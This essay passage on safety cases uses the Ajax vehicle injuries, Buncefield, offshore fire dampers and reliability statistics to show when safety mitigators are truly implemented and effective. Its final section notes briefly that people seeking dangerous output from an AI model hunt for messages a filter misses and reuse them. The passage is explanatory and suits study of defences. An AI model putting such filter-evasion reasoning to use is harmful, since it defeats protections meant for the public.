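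The programme's senior responsible owner, the official accountable for it, stopped the vehicles from moving under their own power in November 2020. Trials resumed early in 2021 and stopped again on 25 June after further injuries and tests. King's team counted 310 people exposed to noise and vibration from Ajax. By December 2021, 238 had returned to duty with no effect on their health and 17 were still under specialist care. Another 11 had been advised to limit their exposure to noise in the long term, 7 of whom had hearing problems before they worked on Ajax. A further 4 had left the forces, some for reasons related to hearing loss. The other 40 had declined an assessment or could not attend one. King could not establish that Ajax caused the hearing loss but thought it might have contributed.

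### What the first two reviews found

No one at the Ministry had a complete record of the incidents. King's team found noise and vibration reports in several places. The counts overlap and cover different periods, so they cannot simply be added together.

| Record | Period | Noise and vibration reports |
|---|---|---|
| Army's central incident cell | To November 2020 | 12 incidents, involving 9 people |
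| General Dynamics' reporting system | December 2018 to May 2021 | 23 reports from Army trials, none from the company's own crews |
| Trials unit's spreadsheet | June 2020 to June 2021 | 75 events with symptoms or possible injury |
| Minutes of the joint safety panel | December 2019 to March 2020 | No injuries, though the panel discussed cuts and twisted ankles |

An official who looked only at the Army's central record would have seen a minor problem. Responsibility for risk was also divided. DE&S kept the overall project risk register, the Army managed some of the programme's risks, and the joint panel reviewed particular hazards. King recommended that a single forum, under the programme's senior responsible owner, consider the status of all the safety risks. He also judged that the warnings together justified halting the trials, though perhaps no single one did.

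General Dynamics' own crews firmly denied having the problems that soldiers described, and DE&S had to weigh Dstl's advice against the company's. A proper summary would have shown that disagreement to whoever signed the safety case. King found that DE&S had not accurately passed on what Dstl and other experts thought of the risk. In December 2021 Quin, then procurement minister, told the Commons in *Defence Ministerial oral statement on the AJAX programme* that the failure was "complex and systemic" and that the Army had tacitly expected soldiers to put up with vibration.

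The number of limitations had itself become a problem. The National Audit Office counted 27 on Ajax vehicles in September 2021, of which 22 concerned safety. A crew must observe every limitation that applies at a given time. If all 22 applied every day and a crew kept to each on 99 days in 100, independently of the rest, it would break at least one on about one day in five. The Army's technical safety team had already expressed concern in September 2019 about relying on limitations to deal with a range of hazards, though the hazards it listed did not yet include noise and vibration.

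Clive Sheldon, a senior barrister, then spent a year investigating why the warnings had not reached the top. He found that DE&S had discouraged Dstl from sharing technical concerns directly with the Army's safety team. Staff hesitated to report noise and vibration until they fully understood the problem, and some saw reporting it as a sign of failure. The programme had also treated July 2020 as an "immovable" date for its first operational milestone, which led it to compromise on safety. Reports to ministers were too optimistic and left out dissenting views.

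Sheldon blamed no individual and described the failures as institutional. He also had reason to think the worst was over. The Ministry's most senior official had told MPs in January 2023 that there was now a "workable solution" to the noise and vibration, and the vehicle had passed its user trials.

### The declaration of November 2025

Initial operating capability is the point at which a first, limited force can deploy with new equipment. Ajax met the criteria on 23 July 2025 and the Army declared the milestone on 15 September, according to an answer from the minister that an MP read out in a debate reported by Westminster Brief. The government announced it on 5 November. (Some accounts give 6 November.)

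Luke Pollard, the Minister for Defence Readiness and Industry, said in an answer to a parliamentary question that the criteria covered training, equipment, personnel and safety, among other areas (Pollard, 2026, *Ajax Vehicles*). A checklist of this kind has the same weakness as a hazard register read line by line, because a vehicle can pass under every heading while the remaining problems under each add up to something serious.

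The day before the announcement, Pollard had also asked the programme's senior responsible owner, the National Armaments Director and three of the Army's most senior commanders for reassurance that Ajax was safe (Felstead, 2026, *UK MoD to spend another £2.2 billion to fix Ajax*). He received written assurances, and UK Defence Journal's *Ajax programme boss sacked after safety failures* quotes the phrase "demonstrably safe". If all five relied on the same briefings, their agreement added little to what was in the briefings.

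On 22 November 2025 soldiers operating Ajax on Exercise Titan Storm, on Salisbury Plain, reported symptoms of noise and vibration, and the Army stopped the exercise. Pollard (2025) told Parliament four days later that about 30 people had symptoms, none of them life-threatening, and that nobody had gone to hospital. He paused the use of Ajax for training. Felstead puts the number of soldiers at 33, while Pollard's January 2026 update put it at 35. Doctors concluded that two of the 35 had symptoms unrelated to Ajax, which may account for the difference.

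In December another soldier reported vibration symptoms during testing, and Pollard halted the trials too. He had also ordered a review of the advice he and others had received. *‘Angry is an understatement’* (Markson, 2026) reports the review's finding that the briefings were accurate in calling Ajax safe to operate but "did not reflect the full breadth of known aggregated safety risk", particularly on vibration injuries and the programme's history. Pollard said this omission had directly contributed to the decision to declare the milestone. He withdrew the declaration, and the programme's senior responsible owner left the post.

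This finding is the closest the Ajax affair comes to a direct test of the integrated summary. "Known" means that someone in the Ministry already had the information, and "aggregated" means that the omission concerned the risks taken together. A briefing can describe a vehicle as safe, and be accurate on its own terms, but omit how much that safety depends on everything going to plan. Pollard had an obvious interest in blaming the advice he was given, but the independent review that followed reached a similar view of how concerns had been passed upwards.

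### A combination of causes

The Army Safety Investigation Team spent the winter examining why soldiers had fallen ill. Pollard (2026) told Parliament on 28 April that the team had found no single cause and that noise and vibration were below the legal limits. The likely explanation was a combination of wrong track tension, loose or missing bolts on the engine deck, cold crews, poor air inside the vehicle, and differences in training and experience.

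If the team was right, a list of hazards could easily omit this one. British law limits noise and vibration in separate regulations, and neither set contains a lower limit for a crew that is also cold and breathing bad air. The Nimrod fire was similar, in that fuel and a hot duct were dangerous only in combination.

The list of contributing factors could also mean that the team did not find the main cause of the illness, and the team offered its explanation only as likely. The explanation would be stronger if a trial reproduced the symptoms by combining the factors and made them go away by correcting the tracks, the bolts, the heating or the air. The Ministry is planning changes to air filtration, crew heating and the electrical power supply, which could provide part of this test if it introduces them one at a time.

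*The Armoured Cavalry Programme* (2026), a Ministry of Defence statement of 14 July, describes a second review, conducted outside the Army by a panel of 51 independent experts from defence, science, medicine and industry. The panel made 41 recommendations under four headings: technical matters and maintenance; training; environment, motion sickness and psychological factors; and vibration and noise. It agreed with the Army's investigators that Ajax is safe "when operated and maintained within the correct parameters", but added that its users' experience had to improve.

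### Whether "the correct parameters" are a mitigator

The Ministry had already taken this position in March, when it cleared the vehicle "when maintained and operated as designed", as Shephard Media's *UK MoD clears British Army’s Ajax* reports. Attaching a condition is not evasive. Every aircraft has a maximum speed and every crane a maximum load, and these limits don't make them unsafe.

However, the condition acts as a mitigator. Keeping the tracks at the right tension, tightening the deck bolts, limiting the time inside and training the crew are measures meant to make harm less likely. If the vehicle is safe only when people carry them out, the safety case relies on them, and each one needs an owner and evidence that it works, just as a steel shield or a fire extinguisher does. The Ministry therefore has to show that units in the field keep Ajax within the parameters, and that crews stay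 well when they do.

Titan Storm is evidence against the first of these claims. Less than three weeks after the government announced that Ajax was ready, some of the vehicles had slack or overtight tracks and missing bolts. Those vehicles did not meet the parameters, which is comparable to an inspector finding that a physical part was missing.

The checks are also demanding. Officials told the Commons Public Accounts Committee that using Ajax properly requires a maintenance check every time it stops. The 23 vehicles on exercise Titan Storm would need 230 checks a day if each stopped ten times. If crews did 99% of them properly, two or three a day would still go wrong, and mistakes would be more likely when crews were tired or in a hurry. The committee's chairman, Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, called the advice "an insult to intelligence", according to Nation.Cymru's *Welsh-built armoured vehicle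 may never be fit for combat*. The committee argued in its report that a vehicle which injures soldiers outside "rigid parameters" would be of little use in battle.

That complaint is partly about military usefulness, but it also bears on safety. The Ministry warns in its own policy that a mitigator is unlikely to be effective if people cannot easily put it into practice. A reconnaissance crew under fire will not stop to inspect the vehicle's bolts. If the safety case covers the vehicle only when it is regularly checked, it leaves out the use the Army bought it for, and someone would have to accept the additional risk of combat separately.

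The second claim, that crews stay well inside the parameters, needs its own evidence. The Army's investigators found noise and vibration below the legal limits on an exercise that made soldiers ill, so keeping to those limits cannot be enough. The parameters would also need to cover at least the temperature and air quality in the crew compartment, and the Ministry would need to write them down before the next exercise. Otherwise it could attribute any new illness to something that had been out of range that day, and no illness could count as evidence against the claim that Ajax is safe.

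Events in 2020 show why compliance is not enough. The safety cases of that period also relied on limits that crews had to observe, and the trials went ahead under those controls, but King's team concluded that the controls were insufficient. On Titan Storm, the investigators instead pointed to vehicles that were outside the required condition. A claim that depends on limits can fail because the limits are inadequate or because the required conditions are not met, and readers cannot identify either problem from a summary that reports only that limits exist.

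Some of the Ministry's later changes make the condition easier to meet. In April Pollard promised to name separate people in the chain of command for operating the vehicles and for maintaining them, so that a commander who is keen to drive cannot override the need for repairs. Money announced in November 2026 will pay for an automatic track tensioner, subject to trials, according to Fox and Lion's *UK adds £2.2bn to Ajax budget after safety review* (2026). Safety engineers prefer measures built into the machine, like this one, to procedures that people have to remember. The tensioner would need testing too, but the Ministry could test the design once and then inspect the tensioners, without depending on every crew at every stop.

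### The Simcock Review

Jonathan Simcock, a former head of the government's Infrastructure and Projects Authority, examined the events leading up to the declaration. The Ministry published his review on 30 November 2026. He wrote that, with hindsight, the vehicle had been "well short" of the quality needed for real operations. Design and build faults had left it unreliable, impractical to train on and hard to operate. They had also made it hard to maintain, which weakens any safety claim that depends on good maintenance.

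Simcock called the programme's safety culture "outdated and immature". LBC's *Troubled Ajax Army vehicle programme had serious safety failures, review finds* quotes his finding that leaders often disregarded staff concerns and handled information poorly. Nation.Cymru's *Troubled Ajax army vehicle programme had serious safety failures, review finds* reports that some of the soldiers who tested Ajax felt the Army had used them as "crash test dummies". Simcock found no evidence that leaders had knowingly hidden safety concerns from ministers, and pointed instead to optimism, poor communication and a failure to listen.

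He also noted that many of these shortcomings had been evident to Sheldon three years earlier, although the leadership had changed completely in between. This suggests that a better document would not have been enough. The trials unit's commander put the objection to the calculator in writing in February 2020, and Dstl gave its warnings directly to the people responsible, who read them and carried on.

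A summary could still have helped in 2025, because by then the decision lay with a minister, Pollard, who was asking whether the vehicle was safe. The five assurances gave him a conclusion but little information he could use to question it. To help, a summary would have had to include the earlier injuries, the limits on which the safety claim depended, and the views of those who disagreed. Pollard could then have asked whether the units on Salisbury Plain could keep to those limits.

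The Ministry accepted Simcock's findings and kept the programme. It added £2.2 billion to the budget, mainly for maintenance and support, which took the total to about £8.5 billion. Limited training has resumed, and General Dynamics now reports to Pollard's office every 30 days on the quality of its work.

### Combined failures on Starliner

Boeing's Starliner capsule is a second recent case. In June 2024 it carried two NASA astronauts to the International Space Station on its first flight with a crew. Helium leaked from the propulsion system, and five of the small thrusters that steer the capsule stopped working as it approached the station. Four later recovered. NASA brought the capsule back without the astronauts that September, and they came home in a SpaceX capsule the following March.

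NASA's investigation report, released in February 2026, attributed the danger to a combination of hardware failures, failures of leadership and culture, and gaps in qualification testing, which is meant to show that parts work in flight conditions. Helium pressure pushes propellant to the thrusters, so a helium leak and a thruster fault both reduce the crew's ability to steer. A register could have a sound entry for each fault and still need another for the two together, with an estimate of how many thrusters the capsule can lose at a given helium pressure before the crew loses control.

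## When a planned mitigator counts as implemented

An integrated hazard summary lowers its estimate of total risk for each mitigator, so it understates the risk if some of them are only planned. A mitigator counts as implemented when it is present, switched on and maintained in the system as people actually use it, over the whole range the safety case claims for it.

### Six stages and the evidence for each

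During a fire on an offshore oil platform, the crew shelter in a temporary refuge, which usually has to stay habitable for about an hour. Fire dampers, flaps in the refuge's ventilation ducts, should close when detectors sense smoke or gas. The table tracks a set of dampers from plan to routine upkeep.

| Stage | Evidence that fits it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | A register entry with an owner, a date and a budget | Nobody has designed the dampers |
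| Designed | Approved drawings and a specification, including the closing time | The ducts on the platform differ from the drawings |
| Installed | An inspection of every duct; a configuration record of the exact parts and software fitted | A damper is in the duct but has no connection to the detectors |
| Verified | A test in which smoke at a detector closes every damper | Someone leaves a damper switched off after the test |
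| In use | A dated check of the current settings and of any bypasses | The hinges are rusting |
| Maintained | A history of tests, faults and repairs | Maintenance stops when money runs short |

From installation onwards, the evidence should also state how much of the claimed range it covers. If a refuge has 24 dampers and technicians have tested 22, the coverage is 92%. The total has to come from a count on the platform, because if the other two dampers are missing from the maintenance list, the records will show 22 out of 22. HSE's *Testing regime for offshore TR-HVAC fire dampers & TR pressurisation requirements* (2006) advises operators to identify dampers in awkward places, such as ducts low on the structure that need scaffolding, and to include them in the tests. Smoke can enter through a single open duct, so 92% coverage may give much less than 92% of the protection.

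A mitigator can also return to an earlier stage. Repairs, software updates and even tests can leave it disconnected, so an installation certificate is weak evidence of its current state. Procedures such as the maintenance checks on Ajax go through the same stages, and records of crews carrying them out in the field would show that they are in use.

### Policies, committees and signed-off actions

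A policy that requires a mitigator and a committee that discusses it every month show that people want it and are paying attention to it. They are not evidence that the mitigator is in place, because both could be the same if it were missing.

The Defence Safety Authority, the independent safety regulator within British defence, found this mistake across defence. Its *DSA Annual Assurance Report* (2026), which covers the year to March 2026, describes a tendency to treat governance activity, internal assurance reports and expressions of confidence as if they controlled the risk, and adds that these signs do not reliably predict safe outcomes. Failures most often came from people applying existing policies poorly, not from gaps in the policies, so writing another policy would seldom have helped.

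The organisation that looks after the defence estate had set up a system for managing environmental risks that was "credible on paper but not yet fully assured in practice". It required environmental plans from its contractors but did not routinely test whether they were competent. Military fire crews had too few simulators for practising on real fires. They met the formal standard, but often only at the minimum level, and lacked depth of experience. The Defence Safety Committee, a senior oversight body, had taken little visible collective action in response to the previous year's report.

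The Authority also counts what remains unfinished:

| | Open at start of year | Added | Closed | Open at end of year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations from inquiries | 467 | 51 | 124 | 394 |
| Enforcement actions by the Authority | 35 | 20 | 11 | 44 |

The fall in recommendations is encouraging, but it is partly because few new ones arrived. Four more inquiries were nearly complete at the end of the year and will probably add to the list. Even with no additions, clearing 394 recommendations at the same pace would take more than three years. Enforcement actions rose because many of them concern fuel and gas installations, where repairs take a long time to design, fund and carry out.

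Neither count measures the risk directly. An open recommendation may be almost finished, and the number of enforcement actions depends partly on where inspectors look. A closed recommendation does not prove that the mitigator works. The Authority says that corrective actions are hard to sustain when they depend on changed behaviour, continued funding or leaders' attention. If an inquiry recommends closer supervision on a firing range, the unit could issue an instruction and close the action the same day. An unannounced visit several months later that found the supervisors there would be better evidence.

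There were two safety-related deaths among service personnel during the year, slightly fewer than in each of the two previous years. The decrease is welcome, but the Authority warns against complacency, and the numbers are too small to judge from them whether mitigators are in place.

### Safety-critical elements and independent checks

The offshore industry connects the safety case to the equipment more directly. Piper Alpha had a deluge system to spray water on fires, but Lord Cullen found that the operator had failed to maintain it and that it was commonly switched off, according to an MP in a Commons debate (Hansard, 2003). An inspection in June 1988, shortly before the disaster, missed both problems.

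Under the present British system, the operator first identifies the platform's safety-critical elements. Powell (2008), then head of HSE's offshore division, describes these in *3-year study concludes industry needs stronger focus on asset integrity* as the parts, including computer programs, that are meant to prevent, control or limit a major accident, and whose failure could cause or contribute substantially to one.

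Each element then needs a performance standard that states what it must do. For a fire damper, the standard could require it to close within four seconds of the signal. Fire and explosion regulations require operators to set these standards, according to *Managing fire and explosion hazards on offshore ageing installations* (Holmes, Connolly and colleagues, 2009). Maintenance staff can also test the element against the standard, provided that the figure appears on their work order.

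Finally, an independent competent person checks that the elements are suitable and meet their standards. A 1996 amendment introduced this requirement; before then, a platform needed a certificate of fitness (HSE, *An evaluation of current legislative requirements for verification*). The verifier can watch a test, inspect the equipment, audit the process or review records (Lauder 2012). Watching a test is usually the strongest check, because a verifier who only reads records will repeat any errors in them.

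The verifier's independence has limits. The operator appoints the verifier, as the industry's trade body notes (OGUK, 2012), although HSE inspectors scrutinise the arrangement. The verifier also works from the operator's list of elements and standards, so if the list omits a damper, or the standard requires only that dampers be "suitable", the verifier may have nothing definite to check.

### What inspectors found on ageing platforms

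From 2004 to 2007, HSE tested how well this was working through an inspection programme called Key Programme 3. Its inspectors visited nearly 100 installations, about 40% of those in British waters, belonging to 33 operators. Teams of three scored each topic red, amber or green, and used white for anything untested or without evidence, according to HSE's *Analysis of inspection reports from Asset Integrity Key Programme 3*. A hazard register could usefully include a white category too, because people may otherwise mistake an untested mitigator for a sound one.

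The inspectors found large gaps between the safety cases and the equipment. Many safety cases put the availability of the refuge's fire dampers at about 99%. Inspectors tested 17 refuge ventilation systems and found serious defects in eight and minor ones in five, mostly dampers that did not operate as designed. The trade news site Energy Voice reported that only half of the deluge equipment passed a test and that one backlog of non-routine maintenance had reached 26,000 hours. At 1,800 working hours a year, that is more than 14 years' work for one person. Inspectors rated the physical state of the plant red or amber at 58% of the installations (Offshore Technology).

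Poor testing helps to explain why nobody noticed the state of the dampers. In a full-loop test, a technician applies smoke or gas to a detector on the platform and checks whether the dampers close. Some operators instead sent a signal from the control room. This bypasses the detector, so it can reveal a rusted hinge but not a slow detector, and HSE knew of several recent cases in which detectors in the air intakes took minutes to sense gas. Hinges also had time to corrode when tests were three months apart. HSE recommended weekly tests and wanted anyone testing monthly to justify that with several years of good results.

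The performance standards were often inadequate too. Powell reports that some were too general to measure, and that companies used the same standard on several installations with different equipment. Criteria for passing a test were often missing, so managers onshore could not tell whether the elements met their standards. They did have figures for overdue maintenance, but these are of limited use because a damper can be up to date with its maintenance and still fail to close.

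Some of the neglect was deliberate. The Key Programme 3 report, as quoted in Hansard's *North Sea Oil and Gas Industry* (2009), described an apparent acceptance of declining integrity "knowing that the assets are likely to be sold". A buyer who relied on the seller's safety case would have taken on its claims as well as the worn-out equipment.

Chris Allen of Oil & Gas UK, the trade body, denied that the installations were unsafe, telling Offshore Technology that HSE would otherwise have had a duty to shut them down. He had a point about the 58%, because an amber score can mean an isolated failure, and a walkway in poor condition is not the same as a broken deluge system. HSE had also targeted its inspections, so the results may not be typical of the whole industry. But a regulator's decision to leave a platform open doesn't show that its dampers work. If a safety case relies on 99% availability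 and most of the systems tested have defects, the availability claim is wrong.

When HSE looked again in 2009, it found that operators had dealt with the most serious problems. According to Energy Voice, it also found that verifiers still could not check some safety-critical elements because there was no effective way to measure the performance standard. Deluge systems remain a problem. *Offshore Deluge Systems* (2025), a bulletin from the industry safety group Step Change in Safety, describes inconsistent test results after decades of testing carbon steel pipes with raw seawater. Seawater corrodes steel, so the tests may have helped wear out the systems.

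### The switch at Buncefield

At the Buncefield fuel depot in Hertfordshire, a mitigator was installed and passed its tests but could not work when it was needed. *Buncefield*, the official account of the causes by the COMAH Competent Authority, which regulates major accident hazards, explains how this happened.

On the evening of 10 December 2005, petrol began to flow from a pipeline into Tank 912. At 3.05 the next morning, the gauge that showed the control room how full the tank was stuck, so none of its three alarms could sound as the tank kept filling. A separate high-level switch should have closed the pipeline valves and sounded another alarm, but it did not work. The tank began to overflow at 5.37, and less than half an hour later the petrol vapour exploded. The explosion injured more than 40 people, and the fire burned for five days. Nobody died, but it was early on a Sunday and the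 neighbouring industrial estate was quiet.

The switch had a test lever that had to be horizontal in normal use. Raising the lever set off the alarm circuit, as rising petrol would. Lowering it disabled the switch on Tank 912; that position was useful only in tanks where the same model of switch detected low levels. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal. The manufacturer, TAV Engineering, did not make the padlock's purpose clear, and the installer, Motherwell Control Systems, left it off, apparently thinking it was only there to prevent tampering. After tests, the lever was therefore either down or free to fall.

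The tests gave false reassurance because a technician could raise the lever, hear the alarm, truthfully record a pass and then leave the switch disabled. Someone inspecting the lever afterwards would have noticed the problem only if they knew what the padlock was for. Inspectors therefore need to know what a working mitigator looks like as well as where to find it.

The switch is better described as unimplemented than ineffective. Its sensor and alarm circuit may have been good, and a more sensitive sensor would have made no difference with the lever down. The switch had nothing to keep it on until TAV added a pin that stops the lever from dropping below the horizontal.

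Two other devices in the control room failed at different stages. The supervisors' screen showed a red emergency stop button meant to close all the tank valves, but nobody had connected it, and several supervisors did not know this. The gauge was in use, but it had stuck 14 times in a little over three months, and nobody had found out why.

The depot had the safety report the law required, but a contractor wrote it and the operating company's board never scrutinised it. The COMAH Competent Authority found that parts of the report were "aspirational". For example, the report called for a formal review whenever anyone replaced critical equipment, but nobody carried one out when the depot fitted the new switch in July 2004. Auditors had checked whether management systems existed, but not whether people used them or whether they worked.

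### Credit for a mitigator that is not there yet

British offshore law lets an operator's safety case include planned mitigators. HSE says that under the 2005 regulations, the operator must show that measures to control the risk of major accidents "have been, or will be, taken". This is sensible for a platform still being designed, because nobody is exposed to its hazards yet. The operator must then fit and verify the mitigators before production begins.

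Once people are exposed, the figure for current risk should exclude planned mitigators, as with the aircraft that had not yet been fitted with their shields. The safety case can give a second figure for the risk expected after the mitigators are in place, so that whoever accepts the risk can see how much it depends on unfinished work.

The delay matters as much as the size of the gap. If a hazard without its mitigator has a 1% chance per year of causing a fatal accident, the risk is about 0.25% over a three-month delay and nearly 5% over five years. Delays can last for years. The Defence Safety Authority reports, for example, that an improvement notice for the Navy's support ships has been open since 2021. It also warns that equipment bought in a hurry sometimes enters service without meeting legal requirements, leaving overstretched organisations to deal with the shortfalls while it is in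 use.

Until the mitigator is ready, limits on use have to provide the missing protection. These limits must not depend on the equipment that has failed, which can be hard to arrange. By early April 2004, people at Buncefield knew that Tank 912's previous high-level switch was not working, but they kept using the tank and did not get a new switch until July. Another busy petrol tank went at least nine months without one.

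The depot could have told staff to stop filling Tank 912 at 90%. The tank held 6 million litres, so at 900 cubic metres an hour, the pipeline's flow rate shortly before the explosion, the last 10% would have given them 40 minutes to react. But this would have been little use if the gauge stuck, as it did in 2005, two and a half hours before the petrol overflowed. A stronger limit would have been to accept only a delivery small enough to fit in the tank's empty space, measured by hand. The tank could not then have overflowed even if nobody was watching. The depot would have needed the pipeline's controllers, who worked elsewhere, to agree to this limit, and evidence that they were keeping to it.

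Stopping the activity is the surest limit. During 2025/26, the Military Aviation Authority halted all crewed flying at one unit after finding problems with the unit's safety arrangements. During a halt like this, the unit cannot do its job and its crews get out of practice. The Defence Safety Authority notes that Army aircrew already struggle to keep up their skills because they fly too few hours. A long halt could therefore make the first flights afterwards more dangerous.

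Offshore operators more often write a risk assessment to justify operating with a degraded safety-critical element while they postpone its repair. According to Energy Voice, HSE said in its 2009 review that prompt repair should always come before undue reliance on such assessments. Each postponement may look reasonable because the platform has run without an accident since the previous postponement. One safeguard is to make permission to continue expire on the promised repair date, so that the activity stops unless a named person reviews the risk and accepts it again.

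## When a mitigator counts as effective, alone and with others

A mitigator counts as effective only if, when needed, it reduces the risk by at least the amount the safety case claims. A fire damper can be in place, connected and well maintained, and still be ineffective because it closes too slowly to keep smoke out of a refuge.

Engineers usually measure how reliable a mitigator is by its probability of failure on demand, which is the share of the times it is needed that it fails. If a tank would overfill once in ten years without protection, and its high-level switch fails on 1% of demands, the tank will overflow about once in 1,000 years. The switch is not effective if the safety case claimed that it fails on only 0.1% of demands, but a safety case that claimed 2% could rely on it.

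### Devices that wait for a demand

A high-level switch is idle most of the time, so a fault can stay hidden until the next test or emergency. In their lecture slides *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, Lundteigen and Rausand therefore treat the probability of failure on demand as the average share of time that the device has failed without anyone noticing.

Let λ be the rate at which hidden dangerous faults occur, and T the time between tests. Just after a test, the chance that the device has failed is zero. After a time t it is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt when the number is small. The chance therefore climbs in an almost straight line from zero to λT, and its average is half the peak:

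probability of failure on demand ≈ λT ÷ 2

For a device with two hidden faults per million hours and a test once a year (8,760 hours), this gives 0.000002 × 8,760 ÷ 2, or about 0.9%. Testing twice as often would halve it. On average, the device would pass about 56 annual tests before failing one, so ten clean tests in a row provide little evidence of its failure rate, which has to come from the records of many similar devices.

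The formula holds only if each test finds every hidden fault. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* shows how much this matters, using illustrative figures for a shutdown valve. Operators can fully test the valve only when the plant shuts down, every four years, but they can partially test it every three months by moving it a little way.

| Fault | Rate per year | Does the partial test find it? |
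|---|---|---|
| Solenoid fails to vent | 0.005 | Yes |
| Valve sticks open | 0.004 | Yes |
| Valve does not close fully | 0.001 | No |
| Other, unknown faults | 0.006 | No |

With full tests alone, the probability of failure is 0.016 × 4 ÷ 2, or 3.2%. Partial tests reduce it to about 1.5%. Nearly all of that comes from the last two rows, so even hourly partial tests would leave 1.4%. Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016) write in *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests* that assuming tests find everything is too optimistic in many applications, because a complete test may require deliberately upsetting the process, which can be dangerous. ONR tells its inspectors to reject any claim that a computer system detects 100% of its own faults.

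The test must also leave the device working, which it did not do at Buncefield, and repairs must be quick. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a safety valve deep in a subsea well, with eight hidden faults per million hours and a test every six months. The formula gives about a 1.8% chance that the valve fails when needed. If each repair takes a month because the operator has to hire a rig, and the well keeps producing in the meantime, that adds another 0.6 percentage points.

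Finally, the formula covers only random faults such as wear, not design faults. A damper that is too small for its duct will fail on every demand, however often technicians test its hinges for wear.

### Why layers do not simply multiply

Many safety cases rely on several layers of protection, so that an accident happens only if all of them fail. Suppose a demand arises once in ten years and each of two layers fails 1% of the time. Multiplying gives 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 accidents per year, or 1 accident in 100,000 years.

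That figure is right only if the layers fail independently. Two valves from the same faulty batch may both stick, and a technician who misreads the instructions may set both wrongly. The beta-factor model, a common way to allow for this, assumes that a fixed share of each layer's failures comes from causes that disable all the layers at once.

Suppose each of two layers fails on 1% of demands, and 5% of each layer's failures come from a cause that makes both fail. Both layers then fail from a shared cause on 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.05%, of demands. Each layer fails for separate reasons on another 0.95% of demands, and these failures coincide on 0.0095 × 0.0095, or about 0.009%, of demands. The total is 0.059%. With one demand every ten years, that makes about 6 accidents in 100,000 years, about 85% of them from shared causes.

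| Accidents per 100,000 years | No shared failures | 5% shared | 15% shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Two layers | 1 | 5.9 | 16 |
| Three layers | 0.01 | 5.0 | 15 |

Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities in a safety case would imply that the third layer cuts the risk a hundredfold. But if the layers share 5% of their failures, the third layer cuts the risk by only about 15%. Money for a third valve of the same type might be better spent on making the second one different from the first.

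The 15% column is closer to what happens in practice. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and discussed the failures with the people who ran the equipment. They recommended shares of 11% to 20%, depending on the equipment, where the industry's handbook had used 5% to 7%. Fire dampers had the highest figure. The installations differed widely, and some had no shared failures for certain equipment, so an operator can't safely use the average without checking its own records.

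The timing of tests matters even when the layers fail from separate causes. If technicians test both layers on the same day, both are most likely to have failed just before the next test. The probability that both have failed, averaged over the test interval, is then (λT)² ÷ 3. This is a third more than the (λT)² ÷ 4 that comes from multiplying the two layers' averages. Testing one layer halfway between the tests of the other removes this increase.

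Software is harder to make independent because its failures come from design faults, so two copies of a program will fail on the same input. Separate teams can write different programs for the same job, and Littlewood, Popov and Strigini's *Modelling software design diversity* finds clear evidence that this can be expected to be somewhat more reliable than using a single version. But nobody has a dependable way to show that two complex programs fail independently, and ONR calls this an open question despite significant research.

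The protection system at Sizewell B, a nuclear reactor in Suffolk, had to fail on no more than 1 demand in 10 million. Its designers typically split this into 1 in 1,000 for a computer system and 1 in 10,000 for a second system. The argument for multiplying these figures relied on the second system being simple hardware. ONR, the UK's nuclear regulator, still generally expects a computer system to be paired with simple hardware, though it will consider two different computer systems as a special case. It accepts no claim that a single computer system fails less often than 1 in 10,000 demands.

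A layer's failure can also share a cause with the demand on it, as when a fire burns through the cable that powers the fire pumps. The pumps may pass every test and still be likely to fail in a fire.

### What failure-free tests can prove

The most direct evidence that a mitigator works is a series of realistic trials. If the mitigator fails on a share q of demands, the chance that it passes N independent trials is (1 − q)^N. For a mitigator that fails 1% of the time, the chance of 300 straight passes is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. Such a run would be surprising if the true failure rate were 1% or more, so engineers take it as support for a rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the failure rate after N trials with no failures is 3/N at that confidence level.

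| Claim: fails on fewer than | Passes in a row for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 demand in 10 | 29 | 44 |
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | about 460 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 46,000 |

The computer system at Sizewell B went through 5,000 simulated demands to support the claim that it fails no more than once in 1,000 demands. Testing two layers separately does not show how often they fail together. Engineers would need about 30,000 trials of both layers at once to show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that both fail together no more than once in 10,000 demands.

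If the mitigator fails a trial and engineers fix it, the count of failure-free trials goes back to zero. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that a repair to a program can introduce a new fault worse than the old one, and that only another long run without failures gives confidence that the repair hasn't done so.

The mix of demands in the trials must also match real use. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) gives an example of 3,000 failure-free tests spread over five kinds of demand. The tests support a failure rate below 0.1%, but only six of them involved the rarest kind, which was expected to make up 0.2% of demands. If that kind turns out to make up 10.2%, the upper limit on the overall failure rate rises to about 4%, because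 six passes cannot rule out a 39% failure rate on that kind. Another 300 tests of the rare kind would have kept the limit near 0.1% after this change.

Fast computers have made it practical to run large numbers of simulated tests. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in their 20-year retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, wrote that the main doubt can then become whether the simulation is faithful and whether the program that marks the results can recognise a failure. Many passes are weak evidence if the marking program would also have passed some failures.

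Littlewood and Strigini defend numerical claims about design faults against engineers who reject them altogether as a waste of effort and a temptation to self-delusion. They argue that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone quantifies it, and that a calculation that reveals weak grounds for confidence is useful. Their argument is persuasive as long as the safety case reports the limit the tests support rather than the figure its owner hoped for.

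### When someone is looking for the failure

Rising petrol reaches a switch whether or not the switch is faulty, but burglars, hackers and people trying to get dangerous instructions out of an AI model look for weak points. The bound from failure-free tests does not apply to them, because they choose the demands they place on a mitigator.

Suppose a filter stops all but 1 in 10,000 of the harmful messages that people might send. It would pass 300 random trials 97% of the time. But anyone who finds a message that gets through can resend it and tell others, and the filter will fail each time they use it. In Bishop and Povyakalo's terms, the adversary has shifted all demands to the kind the mitigator handles worst. Random trials don't measure this risk because they estimate an average over all inputs.

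An attacker without skill can still defeat a mitigator by trying often enough. If a mitigator fails on 1% of attempts, someone who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The figure of 300 trials comes from the same calculation.

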